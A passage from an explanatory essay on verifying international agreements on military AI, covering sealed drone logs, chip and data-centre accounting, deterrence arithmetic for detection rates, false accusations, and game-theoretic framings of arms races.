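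A sealed log suits a large, reusable drone better than a cheap one that explodes on impact. Altmann wants drones that destroy themselves to send their data to the console before impact, but a jammed drone can't do that. Altmann also says the extra cost would be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for an aircraft that costs millions, but a tamper-proof box and regular inspections could cost more than a drone like the Molniya.

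The log could also show how long an officer looked at a target and how often the officer rejected the software's suggestions. Current definitions of human control include neither. The log can't show whether the officer was paying attention, but 180 approvals in an hour would be hard to defend.

No government appears to have adopted the system, and Altmann says it still needs testing, including a systematic study of how to cheat. The United States and China could try it without a treaty by giving the fingerprints to an intermediary they both trusted.

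### Counting chips and data centres

Baker and several later researchers propose checking hardware instead of weapons. The most advanced AI models need thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so governments could declare, number and inspect them, much as the nuclear powers did with missiles. Only a small number of companies can make the best chips, so inspectors could start counting there.

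Such accounting would show how much computing power a country has in declared places and, with further checks, whether someone is using it to train a very large model. It would also expose the locations of data centres and perhaps the secrets of the companies inside. Baker thinks governments could accept this, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the chips that train the largest models in separate buildings from those that run military software, so that inspectors checking the training chips don't see the military ones.

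Inspectors might be able to check what a chip did without seeing the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers generated a mathematical proof that a particular language model had produced a given answer. The proof took 803 seconds (over 13 minutes) for one run of a fairly small model. Newer methods and chips will presumably be faster, but they may still be too slow for a busy data centre, which produces answers continuously.

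A government could defeat chip accounting by smuggling chips, making its own in secret or spreading the work among many smaller sites. Even without such evasion, counting data centres would not detect the cheap civilian module in the Zaporizhzhia drone, and a trained model for recognising propane tanks is small enough to send by email. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. That is probably false of the drones that are killing people now, though it might be true of systems that plan whole campaigns.

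### How likely detection has to be

None of these methods would catch every violation, but they could still deter cheating if detection were likely enough. Suppose a government would gain 10 points from cheating if nobody noticed, compared with complying, and would lose 30 if someone did. With a 10% chance of detection, it would gain 6 points on average by cheating (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30). With a 40% chance, it would lose 6 points on average, and at 25% it would break even. A government loses on average by cheating when the chance of detection is higher than G/(G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L is the loss from being caught.

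A modest yearly chance of detection also increases over several years. If inspectors have a 10% chance each year of finding a secret programme that takes three years to complete, they have a 27% chance of finding it in time. That is just enough to deter the government in the example.

The threshold depends on L, the penalty for being caught, as much as on the inspectors, and somebody has to impose that penalty. If it were only a diplomatic protest worth 5 points, detection would have to be at least 67% likely. The promise about trade secrets lost much of its force once China no longer faced the threat of sanctions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that none of these "challenge inspections" has ever taken place. Members have preferred to avoid the consequences of publicly accusing another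 government.

Reducing G, the gain from cheating, also lowers the threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement with verification would be more stable if it made a large lead harder for a cheater to build. In the example, halving G to 5 would lower the threshold from 25% to about 14%.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to an agreement between a leading and a following country to pause the most advanced AI. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a country gains 0.7 from a successful breakout and loses 1.5 from a failed one, so the chance of detection has to reach about 32% to deter cheating. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected about 68% of the time.

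Deterring a rational rival therefore takes much less monitoring than guarding against one who miscalculates. On Gan's assumptions, lowering the chance of successful cheating to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. But neither country would accept more than about 1.7 times the deterrence level, because beyond that the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of the agreement. At that limit, the chance of detecting cheating would be a little under 50%.

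The warning also has to arrive early enough. Mittelsteadt quotes a test from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who said effective verification should detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". In Gan's model, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause. After two years it would need less than six months, because computers keep improving during the pause. An inspection system that was fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow. A sealed log that investigators open a year later also fails Nitze's test if the attack was the start of a war, although it could still expose an army that breaks the rule every week.

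These figures depend on invented payoffs, as Gan says, and no government knows its rival's G and L. They are more useful for showing which changes would help than for choosing the number of inspectors.

### Wrong accusations

Any method of detecting violations will sometimes report one that didn't happen. Suppose an analyst reviews an army's 500 lawful drone attacks in a year and wrongly flags 2% of them, making ten false accusations. If the army also committed four violations and the analyst caught half of them, ten of the twelve accusations would be false.

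False alarms weaken deterrence, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to comply. In the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, if an innocent government had a 20% chance each year of suffering the same penalty by mistake, the chance of catching a guilty one would have to exceed 40% to deter cheating, rather than 25%. A more suspicious analyst could therefore weaken the agreement even while catching more cheats.

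The remedy is to treat an alarm as a reason to ask for evidence. A fast reaction by a drone would lead to a private request for the sealed record of that attack, and a public accusation would follow only if the record was missing, altered or damning. Honest armies have a reason to want this, because without a sealed record they would have little besides their own word to rebut a false charge.

This works only if both sides routinely answer such requests. China has cancelled military contacts when relations were bad, and most suspicious incidents will happen at those times. Fixed random checks, which Altmann also proposes, would help because a request would not have to imply an accusation.

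### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

How much checking an agreement needs also depends on whether the two sides want to cheat. The table gives one country's payoff in two situations that differ in a single number.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Country arms | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in an assurance game | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by arming, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore arm and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 4 if neither armed. Only a penalty for cheating can change this, because even a country that fully trusted its rival not to arm would still arm and get 5. If the rival would respond to cheating by arming too, a cheater gains 1 if undetected and loses 2 if detected, so the chance of detection must be more than one third to deter cheating.

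In the assurance game, arming alone is worth only 3 and mutual restraint is worth 4, so each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. The danger is that one side arms because it fears the other will. With these numbers, a country should restrain itself if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 8, it would need to be only about 29% sure. Checking can be fairly weak here, because it only has to reassure countries that would like to comply, rather than deter cheating.

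Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They think such a race could bring war or a loss of control even for the winner. Gan starts from a prisoner's dilemma for a similar agreement. The difference is mostly about how dangerous it is to win. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone. If that chance were above 34% and Gan's other figures stayed the same, a country would gain less by cheating than by cooperating even if nobody ever noticed, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

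Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, and would cover systems such as autonomous drones in separate agreements. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons looks like an assurance game, since neither side seems to want such a system and each would fear the other's. Drones that complete an attack after losing their radio link look more like a prisoner's dilemma, because an army that had them while its enemy didn't would have a real advantage.

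At the summit in A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called all of military AI a "prisoner's dilemma". If governments believe that about every use of AI, they will demand inspections that some rules don't need and give up on agreements they could have reached. But a government can also mistake a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, and one that secretly planned to cheat would have good reason to describe it that way.

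### Rules that could be checked today

| Rule | Could the two sides check it now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vessels keep a set distance from ships and stop after a collision | Yes | The other side's crews can see and film it |
| No armed uncrewed vessels in an agreed area | Mostly | Patrols and satellites can find surface vessels, but underwater drones are harder to find |
| Armies test AI weapons before using them | In part | Documents and witnessed trials help until the next software update |
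| A person approves each attack by a large, reusable drone | Not yet, but plausibly after the fact | Sealed logs could show it for registered drones, once someone has built and tested the system |
| A person approves each attack by a cheap, single-use drone | No | The drone destroys its own record and may have no radio link |
| No weapon is able to select its own targets | No | The difference is in software that an army can hide or replace |
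| AI never decides to launch nuclear weapons | No | The evidence is inside the most secret systems either country has |
| Nobody trains AI models above an agreed size | In part | Large data centres are visible, but inspectors would need access and could miss hidden chips |

Warnings and hotlines are not in the table because they mostly don't need verification.

The rule about nuclear weapons is probably worth having even though nobody can check it. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rival could observe AI's role in nuclear command. But if neither side wants to break the rule, a public promise and some discussion between the people who run the systems may be enough. By contrast, armies have a strong reason to break the ban on weapons that can select targets, and inspectors have no good way to catch them.

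A small investment in the sealed log could change an answer in the table. Nuclear inspectors had years of practice on easier cases. Baker points out that Washington and Moscow inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the long-range ones, which mattered more. From 2007 Britain and Norway also practised checking the dismantling of a nuclear warhead, using a mock-up so that Norwegian inspectors could learn the job without seeing how a bomb works. The American and Chinese navies could run a similar exercise with two glass boxes and an unarmed drone, in which each side's engineers spend a week trying to fool the other's.
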